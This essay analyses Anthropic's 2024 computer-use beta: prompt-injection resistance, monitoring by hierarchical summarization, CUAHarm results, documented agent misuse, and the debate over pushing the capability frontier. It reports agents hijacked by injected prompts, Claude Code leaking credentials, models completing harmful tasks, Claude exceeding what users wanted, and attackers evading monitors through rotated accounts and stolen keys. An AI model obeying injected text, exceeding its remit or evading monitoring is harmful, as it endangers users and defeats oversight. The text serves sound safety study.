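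A model can become better at resisting some injection attacks and worse at resisting others. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste in themselves. An employee who pastes a stranger's email into the chat exposes the model to this risk even if it has no browser access. Cheaper models have also improved. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small Haiku 5.5, released in October, is much better at ignoring such commands.

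### How much the early release contributed

Agents are much harder to hijack than they were in 2024, when a plain request on a web page could take over Claude. By September 2026, the Shade attacker had succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts to hijack Fable 5.1 through screen control. Nobody can calculate the size of the improvement, because Anthropic published no success rate in 2024. The latest figure may also understate the risk. When Gray Swan built a stronger attacker for programming tasks, near-zero success rates rose above 50%, and Anthropic has not reported a similar upgrade of the attacker for screen control.

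The early release probably deserves only a small part of the credit, because the problem was already known. Landymore reports that a security researcher had tricked Microsoft's Copilot into disclosing emails and bank transactions in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic itself warned of prompt injection on the day the beta opened. Rehberger's demonstration confirmed that warning but showed little that Anthropic's own testers could not have found quickly.

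Most of the later progress seems to have come from probes, automated attackers, paid experts and training on attacks, none of which requires a public release. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Gray Swan's contest with hidden models resembled the closed trial that Anthropic passed over in 2024. In its injection results for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic doesn't trace any defense to an attack reported during the beta.

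Deployment may have helped indirectly. Products with real users gave Anthropic a strong commercial reason to keep working on prompt injection, and public models gave outside researchers something to attack. The browser extension is the best example of learning in stages, since Anthropic greatly improved its safeguards between the first preview and the wider launch. But that happened in 2025, with a different product whose first release was more limited than that of computer use.

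OpenAI offers a rough comparison because it started later. It held back its first agent until about three months after Anthropic's beta, partly because of prompt injection, and in mid-2026 its models were still several times easier to hijack than Claude. Anthropic may have learned something from its head start, but it may equally have put more effort into this problem. Three months is a poor explanation for a gap that remained more than a year later.

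Mythos 5 complicates the early-release argument, which assumes that lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. Anthropic could apply its existing methods of testing and safeguarding to the new model, and no browser attack succeeded with auto mode. But the resistance it had trained into earlier models did not reliably carry over, so it has to test each new model again. Before the beta opened to the public, Anthropic's documentation already gave the advice that has lasted best, which is to limit what an agent can reach and have a person approve important steps.

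## Misuse safeguards and what monitoring the beta taught

Limiting what an agent can reach protects users from attackers, but it does little to stop users who mean harm. A spammer can follow every precaution in Anthropic's documentation and still send spam. To counter such users, Anthropic relied on steering Claude away from some activities and monitoring how customers used the beta. Its published account of that monitoring is the most direct evidence of whether the company learned anything from releasing early.

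### The safeguards at launch

Before the release, Anthropic's Trust & Safety staff tested ways to abuse computer use. They identified four risks, none of which Anthropic judged imminent: creating accounts in bulk, distributing content in bulk, getting around age checks, and filling in forms abusively.

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the testing showed that computer use could help people generate and distribute spam. Before launch, Anthropic therefore built new ways to detect spam and an option to switch off the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

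Anthropic used a system prompt and a group of classifiers to defend against harms it expected, such as the creation of social media accounts. The system prompt gave Claude standing instructions to read before the user's request, and the classifiers were separate programs that labeled requests by the kind of harm they might involve. By August 2025, if a classifier flagged a request as possible spam, Anthropic could automatically add instructions to the system prompt to change how Claude responded. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, listed Anthropic's penalties, which ranged from a warning to a ban on a whole organization, with extra instructions and the loss of computer use in between.

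Outsiders could see little of this. The AI Agent Index lists the release's protections against harmful actions as "Unknown", although Anthropic had mentioned classifiers in its companion post. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a spammer who knows what a classifier detects can evade it. But the secrecy also meant that nobody outside the company could check whether the safeguards worked.

### The election measures

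Anthropic released computer use two weeks before the US election of 5 November 2024. It thought the feature was too limited to add much to existing risks, but monitored requests for election-related activity. It also tried to steer Claude away from generating and posting social media content, registering web domains and interacting with government websites.

This also made Claude less useful to honest users, who may need a government website to renew a passport or file a tax return. Anthropic described the measure as "nudging", which suggests that Claude could still do these things in some cases. It did not publish how often the nudging happened or how often it worked.

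The available figures cover all of Anthropic's products together. *Elections and AI in 2024* (Anthropic, 2024) reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year, including warnings and some bans for repeat offenders. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

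Anthropic argued that chatbots pose less risk than social networks partly because a chatbot mostly talks to one person at a time and so doesn't amplify what it writes. That argument doesn't cover an agent that can post to a social network itself. The beta had been open for only two weeks, and Claude failed at most computer tasks, so the lack of a reported incident is weak evidence about how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic still tests its models for election misuse, most recently with 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests.

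### Monitoring by summarizing summaries

Classifiers work best on requests that are harmful by themselves. Some misuse of computer use consists of actions that look harmless individually, and click fraud is the clearest example. Advertisers pay a website each time someone clicks on an ad, so a dishonest owner can make money by having a machine click on the ads. Each click looks exactly like one a developer would make to test a page.

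Suppose that a user has Claude open a page, click a banner and close the tab 400 times in a day. A classifier that examines one request at a time might give each click a 3% chance of being harmful. None of the 400 would reach the threshold for a warning, and the user's recorded rate of violations would be zero. (These numbers are invented.)

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, described their solution in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). It has four steps:

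1. A model summarizes each interaction, meaning one request to Claude and the response. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the fragments of text and images that a model processes), and the summary is a few hundred. It records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down the types of use, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions.
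3. The model assigns the pattern to a tier of harm, using a written guide with examples. Its instructions also tell it to flag plainly harmful use that the guide doesn't mention.
4. A member of staff reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, that person checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others before Anthropic warns or bans the user.

In the click fraud example, 400 summaries of 300 tokens each total 120,000 tokens, which a model can read all at once. The pattern is then easy to see, because the user visits the same few sites, clicks only on advertisements and never asks whether anything on the page works. A developer testing a website would try other buttons and want to know about errors.

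The method can miss abuse if the monitor looks at one user at a time, because someone who spreads the clicks over 400 accounts leaves only one summary in each. Anthropic had another tool, Clio, for finding patterns across accounts. It groups conversations with similar content and labels each group. *Clio* (2024) describes a case in which the tool found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated and removed the accounts for coordinated abuse.

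Anthropic also ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated a computer, to look for problems it had not anticipated. It used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. The paper gives no details of those problems because Anthropic published no results from API traffic, and the beta was available only through APIs.

### What the reviewers found

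Anthropic's staff checked the first step of hierarchical summarization by comparing summaries written by the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions, some from internal red-teaming and some from real customers. They rated whether each summary was accurate (invented nothing) and complete (left out nothing important), choosing from "yes", "mostly", "partially" and "no". Reviewers rated 96% of the summaries "mostly" or better for accuracy and judged 98% complete enough.

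These are good results, but neither figure is a detection rate, because a summary can be accurate and still not lead to a flag. Sumers and colleagues also measured how well the harm tiers matched human reviewers' judgment and improved the instructions as a result, but they published no numbers. They found the reports on overall usage highly reliable in practice, but acknowledged that the quality of these reports is harder to measure.

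The remaining errors matter more for detecting a single harmful act than for detecting misuse at scale. If 4% of summaries are unreliable, a report based on 400 of them draws on about 16 bad ones, which would be unlikely to hide a click farm. But one bad summary could hide a user who does something very harmful once.

In real traffic, Claude regularly refused requests that broke Anthropic's rules. Excluding known red-teamers, the most harmful behavior the monitoring found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

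The monitor also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its written guide had not explicitly covered, so the open-ended instruction worked at least once. Sumers and colleagues did not say who made these attempts, but they ranked advertising spam as the worst behavior by anyone except known red-teamers, so the attempts probably came from red-teamers.

The monitor found little serious misuse in four months of public use. That fits the premise that misuse does little harm while models are weak, though the monitor may have missed some. Sumers and colleagues called the monitoring method early research and warned that new kinds of harm might emerge as computer use improved. Clio's creators likewise wrote that it can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

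### How much a monitor can miss

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what Anthropic had left unpublished. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, has 104 harmful tasks. Half require an agent to act on a computer, for example by disabling a firewall, stealing login keys or deleting system logs to hide an intrusion. A script then checks the simulated computer to see whether the agent succeeded. The other half are requests that people might also make to a chatbot, such as writing fake news.

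The researchers tested nine models, mostly without trying to trick them. The table shows how five of them did on the 52 computer tasks, first with typed commands and then with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

| Model | Typed commands: completed | Typed commands: refused | Screen control: completed | Screen control: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.9% | 36.5% | 17.3% | 61.5% |
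| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6% | 30.8% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 55.8% | 21.2% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.4% | 1.9% | 88.5% | 0.0% |

All five did more harm with typed commands than with screen control. Agents that used the screen often opened the wrong program and got stuck in it. This supports Anthropic's 2024 view that screen control added little to what a hacker could already do with a model.

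Less reassuringly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed three times as many harmful tasks through the screen as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused far fewer. Anthropic had noticed something similar, reporting in the newer model's system card that the model was more willing than before to continue with harmful requests and sometimes looked for a legitimate motive behind them. It reported the same tendency in the Claude 4 models in May 2025. Each time, Anthropic responded with training, new instructions and monitoring.

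Claude 4 Sonnet refused only 42% of the tasks, so it must have attempted many of the others and failed. Its zero therefore probably doesn't mean that it was safe. The test required models to move the mouse by writing short Python programs instead of using their makers' tools, which may have handicapped some of them.

To find out how much the refusals mattered, Tian and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless versions of the same tasks with typed commands. It refused none and completed 82.7%, compared with 59.6% of the harmful ones. Its safety training therefore prevented a little over a quarter of the harm it could do. This is much weaker protection than Anthropic saw in the beta, but the findings are compatible because few real users were attempting attacks like these, and the benchmark tested models without the additional safeguards Anthropic used in the beta.

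The researchers then had four models monitor agents as they worked. Each monitor could label the task malicious at any step. On average, the monitors caught 77% of the harmful computer tasks and about 94% of the chatbot-style requests, so their miss rate was nearly four times as high on the computer tasks.

They did this well only because they could read the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning. In one task, the user asked the agent to copy photographs "stealthily" so that someone could steal them later. A monitor that saw the instruction and the reasoning flagged the task. The commands created a folder and copied some images into it, which could have been part of a backup, and a monitor that saw only those commands did not flag the task.

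Tian and colleagues also tried Anthropic's hierarchical summarization, which improved detection by up to 13%. Even at best, roughly one harmful task in ten went undetected. However, each CUAHarm task is harmful by itself, so the test did not cover patterns such as click farms, which the method is designed to catch.

The researchers scored monitors only on malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. False alarms matter a great deal in a real product. If 100 of 100,000 users were abusive, and a monitor caught 77 of them but also flagged 1% of the innocent users, staff would have 1,076 reports to read, and only about 7% would concern abusers.

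A monitor with these error rates is still useful against spam, because spammers have to repeat themselves, which gives the monitor many chances to catch them. It protects much less against a user who needs an agent to do something disastrous only once. Anthropic argued for early release mainly as a way to prepare for that second kind of user.

### Documented misuse through the screen and through code

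Anthropic's threat reports describe serious misuse of Claude as an agent, but nearly all of it worked through code. In November 2025, the company reported a cyberattack campaign by a group it suspected of working for a state. AI Magazine (2026) notes that the attackers had Claude Code carry out complex hacking tasks, not just give advice. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, works through files and typed commands.

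The fraud cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report include a chatbot for romance scams, a shop for stolen payment cards and services that create false identities. In another case, a criminal used MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools, to have Claude analyze stolen data and profile victims.

Anthropic later analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common activity was making attack tools, and 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

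Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more advanced cases. One criminal group broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. Within about 34 hours it had collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used agents to check whether security products could detect its malware, and to rebuild the malware whenever a product could.

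Two of the abuses that Anthropic's testers predicted in 2024 also appear in the September report, though in a different form:

- **Mass account creation.** A Russian-speaking criminal ran an "account factory" in which bots signed up to exchanges and marketplaces. They used disguised browser profiles, paid services that solve CAPTCHAs (the puzzles meant to keep bots out) and automated identity checks.
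- **Mass content distribution.** One person in Bangladesh used a script to request fabricated political news from Claude in fixed batches, producing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. A second script uploaded videos to YouTube on a schedule.

Anthropic's testers correctly predicted what people would want to do but were less accurate about how they would do it. Anthropic's descriptions of these two operations don't mention Claude looking at screenshots or moving a cursor. The espionage group used browsers without a visible window to take over victims' WhatsApp accounts, but it controlled the browsers with a software library. Scripts are faster and cheaper than a model that has to process the screen before each click, so an attacker who can write them, or have Claude write them, has little reason to use the screen.

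The reports can't show how common each kind of misuse is, because Anthropic selects the most notable cases from those it caught. Spam sent through computer use, for example, might be frequent but not notable enough to include.

They do undermine one assumption behind the 2024 risk assessment, which was that attackers who needed this much automation probably lacked the knowledge to pose an extreme threat. That may have been correct for the upgraded Sonnet, but by 2026 Anthropic was writing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It found that the high-risk users among the 832 accounts stood out for how they organized AI agents, not for their technical skill.

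The cases also show how attackers can get around monitoring that groups activity by user. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. A French-speaking hacker who targeted European political parties used only stolen API keys for a month. This mixed the attacks with the traffic of the keys' owners, so a summary of such an account would describe mostly legitimate work.

### Which lessons needed a public release

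The table sorts the main lessons from the beta by whether a closed trial could have taught them.

| Lesson | Source of the evidence | Could a closed trial have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use could help spammers | Tests before launch | Yes, Anthropic already knew |
| Summaries of summaries can reveal misuse that single requests hide | Red-teaming and real use | Mostly, if testers imitated click farms and spammers |
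| The worst misuse by ordinary users was limited advertising spam | Monitoring of the beta | No |
| Real cases of harm can be turned into tests for later models | Monitoring of the beta | No |

Anthropic learned from the finding about advertising spam how often real people attempted different kinds of misuse. Red teams can't measure this, because their job is to attempt every kind. The finding helped the company decide where it needed automatic safeguards and where human review was enough. But it was bound to go out of date, because people's reasons for misusing an agent change once the agent becomes reliable.

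Anthropic later adapted real examples of harm found through its monitoring to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and did the same for the Claude 4 models three months later. This is the clearest sign in the published record that the beta improved the testing of stronger models. Anthropic did not publish how many of these tests there were, or an example of one that revealed a problem its own experts had missed.

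Anthropic also kept using hierarchical summarization, and by August 2025 it was using the method to look for harmful cyber activity as well as misuse of computer use. The method was likely to remain useful because it doesn't depend on the mistakes of a particular model. Anthropic could have invented it without a public beta, but had a much stronger reason to do so once thousands of strangers might be using the feature.

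Anthropic learned a more surprising lesson from deploying Claude Code, which at first asked for permission before every file change, command and network connection. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. Most requests were presumably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and the problem appeared within weeks. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working.

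Some users avoided permission requests altogether by using a setting that turns them off, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations. Anthropic first reduced the number of requests by 84% with a sandbox in which Claude could work mostly without asking. Auto mode's classifier now makes many of the remaining decisions. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude goes further than the user wanted.

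These findings weaken Anthropic's 2024 advice to keep a human in the loop. But the advice covered only sensitive tasks, and people may still think carefully about an occasional request to make a payment or delete a folder.

A closed trial could probably have revealed this fatigue if it had lasted several weeks and included ordinary users who didn't feel watched. Public access mattered more for three flaws in Claude Code that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026. Each flaw let a project from the internet run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. But Anthropic found another serious weakness itself in February 2026, when one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The company ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the employee's login credentials in 24 of those runs.

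## Earlier statements about not pushing the capability frontier

The beta may have led Anthropic's competitors to move faster, a drawback that Anthropic left out of its 2024 argument but had written about before. In its early years, the company said it did not want to speed up AI progress. Some people who had spoken to Amodei believed it had gone further and promised not to push the capability frontier, the highest level of ability among existing models. Most of the dispute concerns the public frontier, the highest level among models that the public can use.

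### What Anthropic wrote

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, posted on 8 March 2023, gives the fullest early account. Anthropic described capabilities research there as work that makes models generally better at any sort of task. It wrote that it generally did not publish this work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even when it published nothing about them. As an example, it said it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had since begun to deploy Claude, now that the model was closer to the public state of the art.

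These sentences are vaguer than the promise critics later took them to be. Anthropic gave its wish not to advance capabilities as a reason for withholding research papers, not as a rule about when to release products. The remark about demonstrations applies more directly to computer use, since a public beta is a demonstration that any developer can try, but thinking carefully about a release does not rule it out.

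Earlier on the same page, Anthropic made a stricter statement that it must make "every effort" to avoid letting research motivated by safety speed up the deployment of dangerous technologies. It also warned that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It called the choice a balancing act but gave no rule for striking the balance.

Anthropic thought safety research needed frontier models because large models differ in kind from small ones, and some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. It also argued that certain safety methods work only on large models, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need access to them to prove it. These are reasons to build and study a strong model, but they don't require a company to sell one or be first with a new feature. In 2022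 Anthropic had studied its model without releasing it publicly.

Anthropic also wrote in *Core views* in March 2023 that it would soon make commitments, in terms outsiders could understand, to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. These commitments became the RSP six months later. A careful reader of *Core views* could therefore tell that a formal rule was coming and that it would be based on danger rather than on Anthropic's position relative to other companies.

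Amodei's emphasis in interviews changed over the same period. In 2022, he said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, build models far bigger than other organizations' or stir up excitement about the latest advances. He said it should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art.

In 2023, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Amodei what Anthropic would do once a single training run cost $10 billion. Amodei said the company could fall behind the frontier, though he doubted that research on weaker models would be worth much, or it could stay at the frontier and accept the trade-offs. He thought the trade-offs were positive overall, but that there was "a lot in both directions". He also supported companies or governments choosing to scale more slowly than they could if the danger became serious enough.

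In the same interview, he said that models would have to take on extended tasks, but that "we may want to limit that to some extent" because a limit might make some safety problems easier. Computer use was a step towards extended tasks. Anthropic didn't discuss such a limit in its October 2024 posts, although the first users of computer use were already trying tasks with hundreds of steps.

### Why Anthropic held Claude back in 2022

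*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that Anthropic had trained the first Claude by the summer of 2022, but Amodei decided not to release it because he wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told TIME, "but it's not totally clear-cut." Perrigo estimated that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

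Amodei described the decision again in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026. He said Anthropic waited until another company released a model, then concluded that the arms race had started and that it could release its own. He thought the world had "probably" gained a few months, and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

Anthropic and Amodei have given different reasons for waiting. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it had put safety research first, while Amodei later cited the race and, at another event, uncertainty about whether the model was safe. These reasons are compatible, and the race was probably one of them from the start. Anthropic's 2023 remark about the smaller gap to the public state of the art makes little sense unless being ahead had been a reason to wait.

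In October 2023, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, analyzed Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a "costly signal", a statement or action that observers have more reason to believe because the sender would lose something by not following through. One type, which they call tying hands, relies on a public commitment that would embarrass its maker if broken. Another relies on losses that the sender continues to bear over time. They put the delay in the second group because Anthropic gave up early users and revenue to avoid setting off the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke.

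This distinction helps in judging what came later. Anthropic showed in 2022 that it was willing to wait, but it never publicly promised to wait again, so it remained free to act differently in the future.

It is also uncertain how much the delay achieved. One forum commenter guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. If so, private demonstrations can also start a race, which fits Anthropic's concern in *Core views* about demonstrations "even without publication".

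### What people remembered Amodei saying

The promise not to push the frontier comes mainly from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that Amodei had described a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's post reporting this was later taken down, so his words survive in other people's quotations.

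Those quotations circulated in March 2024, after Anthropic released its Claude 3 models. The main discussion was under *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, commented that he had discussed Anthropic's scaling policy with Amodei at some length in late October 2022 and had come away with the same impression. He understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones to the public, waiting for someone else to advance the frontier before catching up. Branwen thought the first two generations of Claude had fit this policy.

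A critic of the company later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same understanding. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a different account in the March 2024 thread. Before joining, he had tried to work out the company's strategy, and he had never concluded that it ruled out advancing the state of the art. He remembered a "more amorphous" strategy, closer to thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. He said that the strategy had since become more definite, and that Anthropic would write RSP commitments to ensure that it did not contribute to catastrophic risk, then scale and deploy only within them.

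Hubinger later added that he had heard of the supposed promise only once before Claude 3. Someone replied that another Anthropic employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined, but Hubinger disputed that account of the employee's remarks. In a separate conversation, several employees said that staying behind the frontier may have been the company's strategic priority in practice at the time, without ever being an explicit policy.

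All these people could be reporting honestly. An executive who says "we don't want to push the frontier" may be describing current plans, while an investor may hear a condition of the deal. Moskovitz and Branwen spoke to Amodei separately, which makes it less likely that either invented the idea. However, Branwen was recalling a conversation from well over a year earlier, and his version is stricter than Moskovitz's, which allows a launch that advances the frontier slightly.

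Branwen concluded that he should have read the RSP more carefully, and did not accuse Amodei of lying. He said he would probably stop sharing ideas with Anthropic for a while to see how things worked out.

### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, seven and a half months before computer use. Its *Model Card Claude 3* (2024) claimed that Opus, the largest of the three models, "sets a new standard" in reasoning, mathematics and coding. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote of pushing the boundaries of AI capabilities and said its hypothesis was that being at the frontier was "the most effective way to steer" AI development towards good outcomes.

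People then argued partly about whether Opus had advanced the frontier. Willison's *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* called Opus's scores a very big deal because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since OpenAI released it. But Anthropic's main table mostly used scores from the original GPT-4. Commenters on the LessWrong thread compiled results for the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which did better than Opus on every benchmark where both had a score. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer Turbo model.

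GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus performed similarly in independent tests. On 267 word puzzles from The New York Times, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* concluded that Claude had matched GPT-4 without gaining major new abilities. The researcher Lawrence Chan at first wrote that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier. After using it for a day, he still held that view but thought Opus was moving the frontier "at least a little", with noticeable advantages in coding and mathematics that the benchmarks had not captured.

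One critic in the thread argued that Anthropic had misled people whether or not Opus outperformed its rivals. If it didn't, the marketing was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had broken with the impression it had given for years that it would not push the frontier. The critic conceded that Anthropic had never, to their knowledge, explicitly said this, but thought it had strongly implied it and had probably benefited, because engineers who care about safety would rather join a company that they believe isn't racing. The critic also quoted a leaked pitch to investors, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

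Defenders offered several replies:

- **Anthropic meant to stay on the frontier, not behind it.** Chan thought that its actual statements were closer to this, and that the idea of staying behind was more of an atmosphere around the company. He agreed that Anthropic had benefited from it among effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI.
- **The pitch to investors did not contradict the reported policy.** Branwen pointed out that a company can be far ahead in what it has built without releasing its best model. It could also aim to outpace new entrants while staying level with OpenAI.
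- **Competition takes money from other developers.** Investors might otherwise have funded OpenAI or a startup that cared less about safety. A critic doubted that OpenAI had found it meaningfully harder to raise money, and said that this benefit would not excuse telling investors and safety advocates different things.
- **The RSP had made Anthropic's position clear.** The critic answered that its language was consistent with pushing the frontier but also with staying behind it. If Anthropic had changed its policy, it should have described the old one, the new one and the reasons.

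I think the last exchange matters most, but it should be considered separately from the question of promises. A company may reasonably change a plan when its circumstances change, but people who took a job or invested because of the old plan can reasonably expect to be told. When Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, critics were still complaining that the company had not clarified its position.

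Defenders later added that some critics had treated one line about a "wish" as a binding promise, and that no one should expect a company with billions of dollars in investment to hold back its best products indefinitely. That is sensible advice for investors, but it is less helpful to Anthropic, whose argument for voluntary safety policies depends on people believing that a company will keep to its intentions when competition increases, even when doing so hurts its business.

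### Did computer use break a commitment?

Anthropic advertised the upgraded Sonnet as the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta. Its companion post called the skill "a significant breakthrough in AI progress", said Claude was the state of the art among models that work from the screen, and described computer use as the next frontier. The upgraded model also had a leading score in software engineering and improved from 36.0% to 46.0% on the airline tasks in TAU-bench, which tests how well agents use tools.

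Branwen's version of the promise is the easiest to judge. If Anthropic was supposed to wait until someone else had moved first, the beta broke the rule, as Anthropic's own announcement proves. Moskovitz's version depends on what counts as a meaningful advance. Claude led on OSWorld but still failed at most of the tasks. The claim of a breakthrough supports calling the beta a meaningful advance, but the results for actual users are evidence against it.

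In March 2024, Anthropic publicly described being at the frontier as the best way to steer AI, so people following the company had little reason to expect it to delay computer use that October. If Anthropic broke its word about not pushing the frontier, it had probably already done so, either with Claude 3 or when it adopted the new strategy without telling the people who relied on the old one. In that case, computer use was a further departure from a policy Anthropic had already abandoned. It was also a clearer departure than Claude 3, whose lead over GPT-4 people could dispute.

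The second possibility, which fits the public documents best, is that Anthropic had made no such commitment and the RSP was the rule in force. Anthropic had said in advance that it would make formal commitments, it published them, and it judged the October release against them. It found that Claude still needed only ASL-2 safeguards, so the RSP permitted the release.

But an ASL rating can't show whether a release makes a race worse. The RSP's thresholds measure how dangerous a model is, not how far ahead of its competitors it is or how they will respond. A harmless product can draw money and talent into building a dangerous one. Anthropic was worried about this kind of indirect effect in 2022. Its 2023 statement about making every effort not to accelerate dangerous deployments also covers it, and the company never said it had withdrawn that statement.

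A third defense is that computer use did not advance the frontier in the sense that matters, because it mainly let Claude apply skills it already had. This is a reasonable argument about catastrophic misuse in 2024 but a weak one about the frontier. Anthropic had to train Claude specifically to control a screen, and even if all the underlying skills already existed, the public had not been able to use them this way through a leading model.

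The companion post also told competitors something about how to build computer use, in its remarks on pixel counting and on training with a few simple programs. The work it described was capabilities research as *Core views* defines it, which Anthropic generally did not publish. The post contains no training recipe, so it disclosed little, but it would have been useful to a rival deciding whether to collect recordings of thousands of programs or start with a simple one such as a calculator.

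### Being ahead in 2022 and in 2024

Anthropic saw its lead as a reason to wait in 2022, but mentioned that lead in its 2024 announcement of computer use. In 2023 Amodei explained the first reversal, Anthropic's decision to sell a chatbot after ChatGPT, by saying that someone else had started the race, so holding Claude back no longer prevented one. This explanation applies less easily to computer use, because Anthropic was again ahead, as it had been before ChatGPT, and no other leading developer had yet offered the public an agent that worked through the screen.

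By 2024, a general race was well under way and rivals were already working on agents, so another delay would probably have changed less than an earlier one. Outside tests had also made Anthropic less uncertain about the model's safety, and the company had grown to around 500 employees and raised more than $7 billion.

The potential gain from waiting may have been as large in 2024 as in 2022, though. ChatGPT appeared about three months after Anthropic decided to hold Claude back, and Amodei estimated that the delay gave the world "a few months". OpenAI released a computer-using agent three months after Anthropic's beta. If OpenAI would have released it on the same date anyway, Anthropic would have lost about three months as the first mover by applying the 2022 rule again. If Anthropic's release led OpenAI to release sooner, waiting might have delayed such agents for longer.

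Amodei compared the 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two companies can each release a risky feature or wait. If both wait, each gains 3 points. If both release, each gains 1. If only one releases, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Releasing is better for each company whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Yet both would be better off if both waited than if both released.

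Amodei told TIME that he wanted to change the industry so that companies no longer faced this choice. In the example, any reward for waiting worth more than 1 point would be enough, whether it came from customers, regulators or potential employees. Anthropic received some such reward after 2022, since many people in AI safety saw the delay as proof that the company meant what it said. With computer use, Anthropic made the ordinary commercial choice and took the first-mover's payoff instead. This shows that by 2024 the incentives had not changed enough to make waiting attractive, even to the company that had waited before.

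### Did the release hurry Anthropic's rivals?

Several groups were working on screen control before October 2024. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Controls Computers* described a race among companies to build models that could operate desktop applications. The main systems around the release were:

| Date | Developer | System | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2024 | Adept | Models trained to operate computer applications | Amazon hired Adept's leaders and other staff in July 2024 |
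| Before October 2024 | Open Interpreter | Software that lets a language model control programs on a user's computer | Open source |
| Shortly before the beta | Microsoft | OmniParser, which finds windows and buttons in screenshots | Research tool |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic | Computer use | Any developer |
| 11 December 2024 | Google | Project Mariner, an agent that works in the Chrome browser | Selected testers |
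| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI | Operator, an agent with its own browser | US subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT plan |

Google followed Anthropic after 50 days and OpenAI after 93. Very probably neither company started its project in response. OpenAI's first agent outscored Claude on OSWorld, which would have been hard to achieve from scratch in three months. The belief Axios reported in October 2024, and the later report that worries about prompt injection were delaying OpenAI's launch, also suggest that work began earlier.

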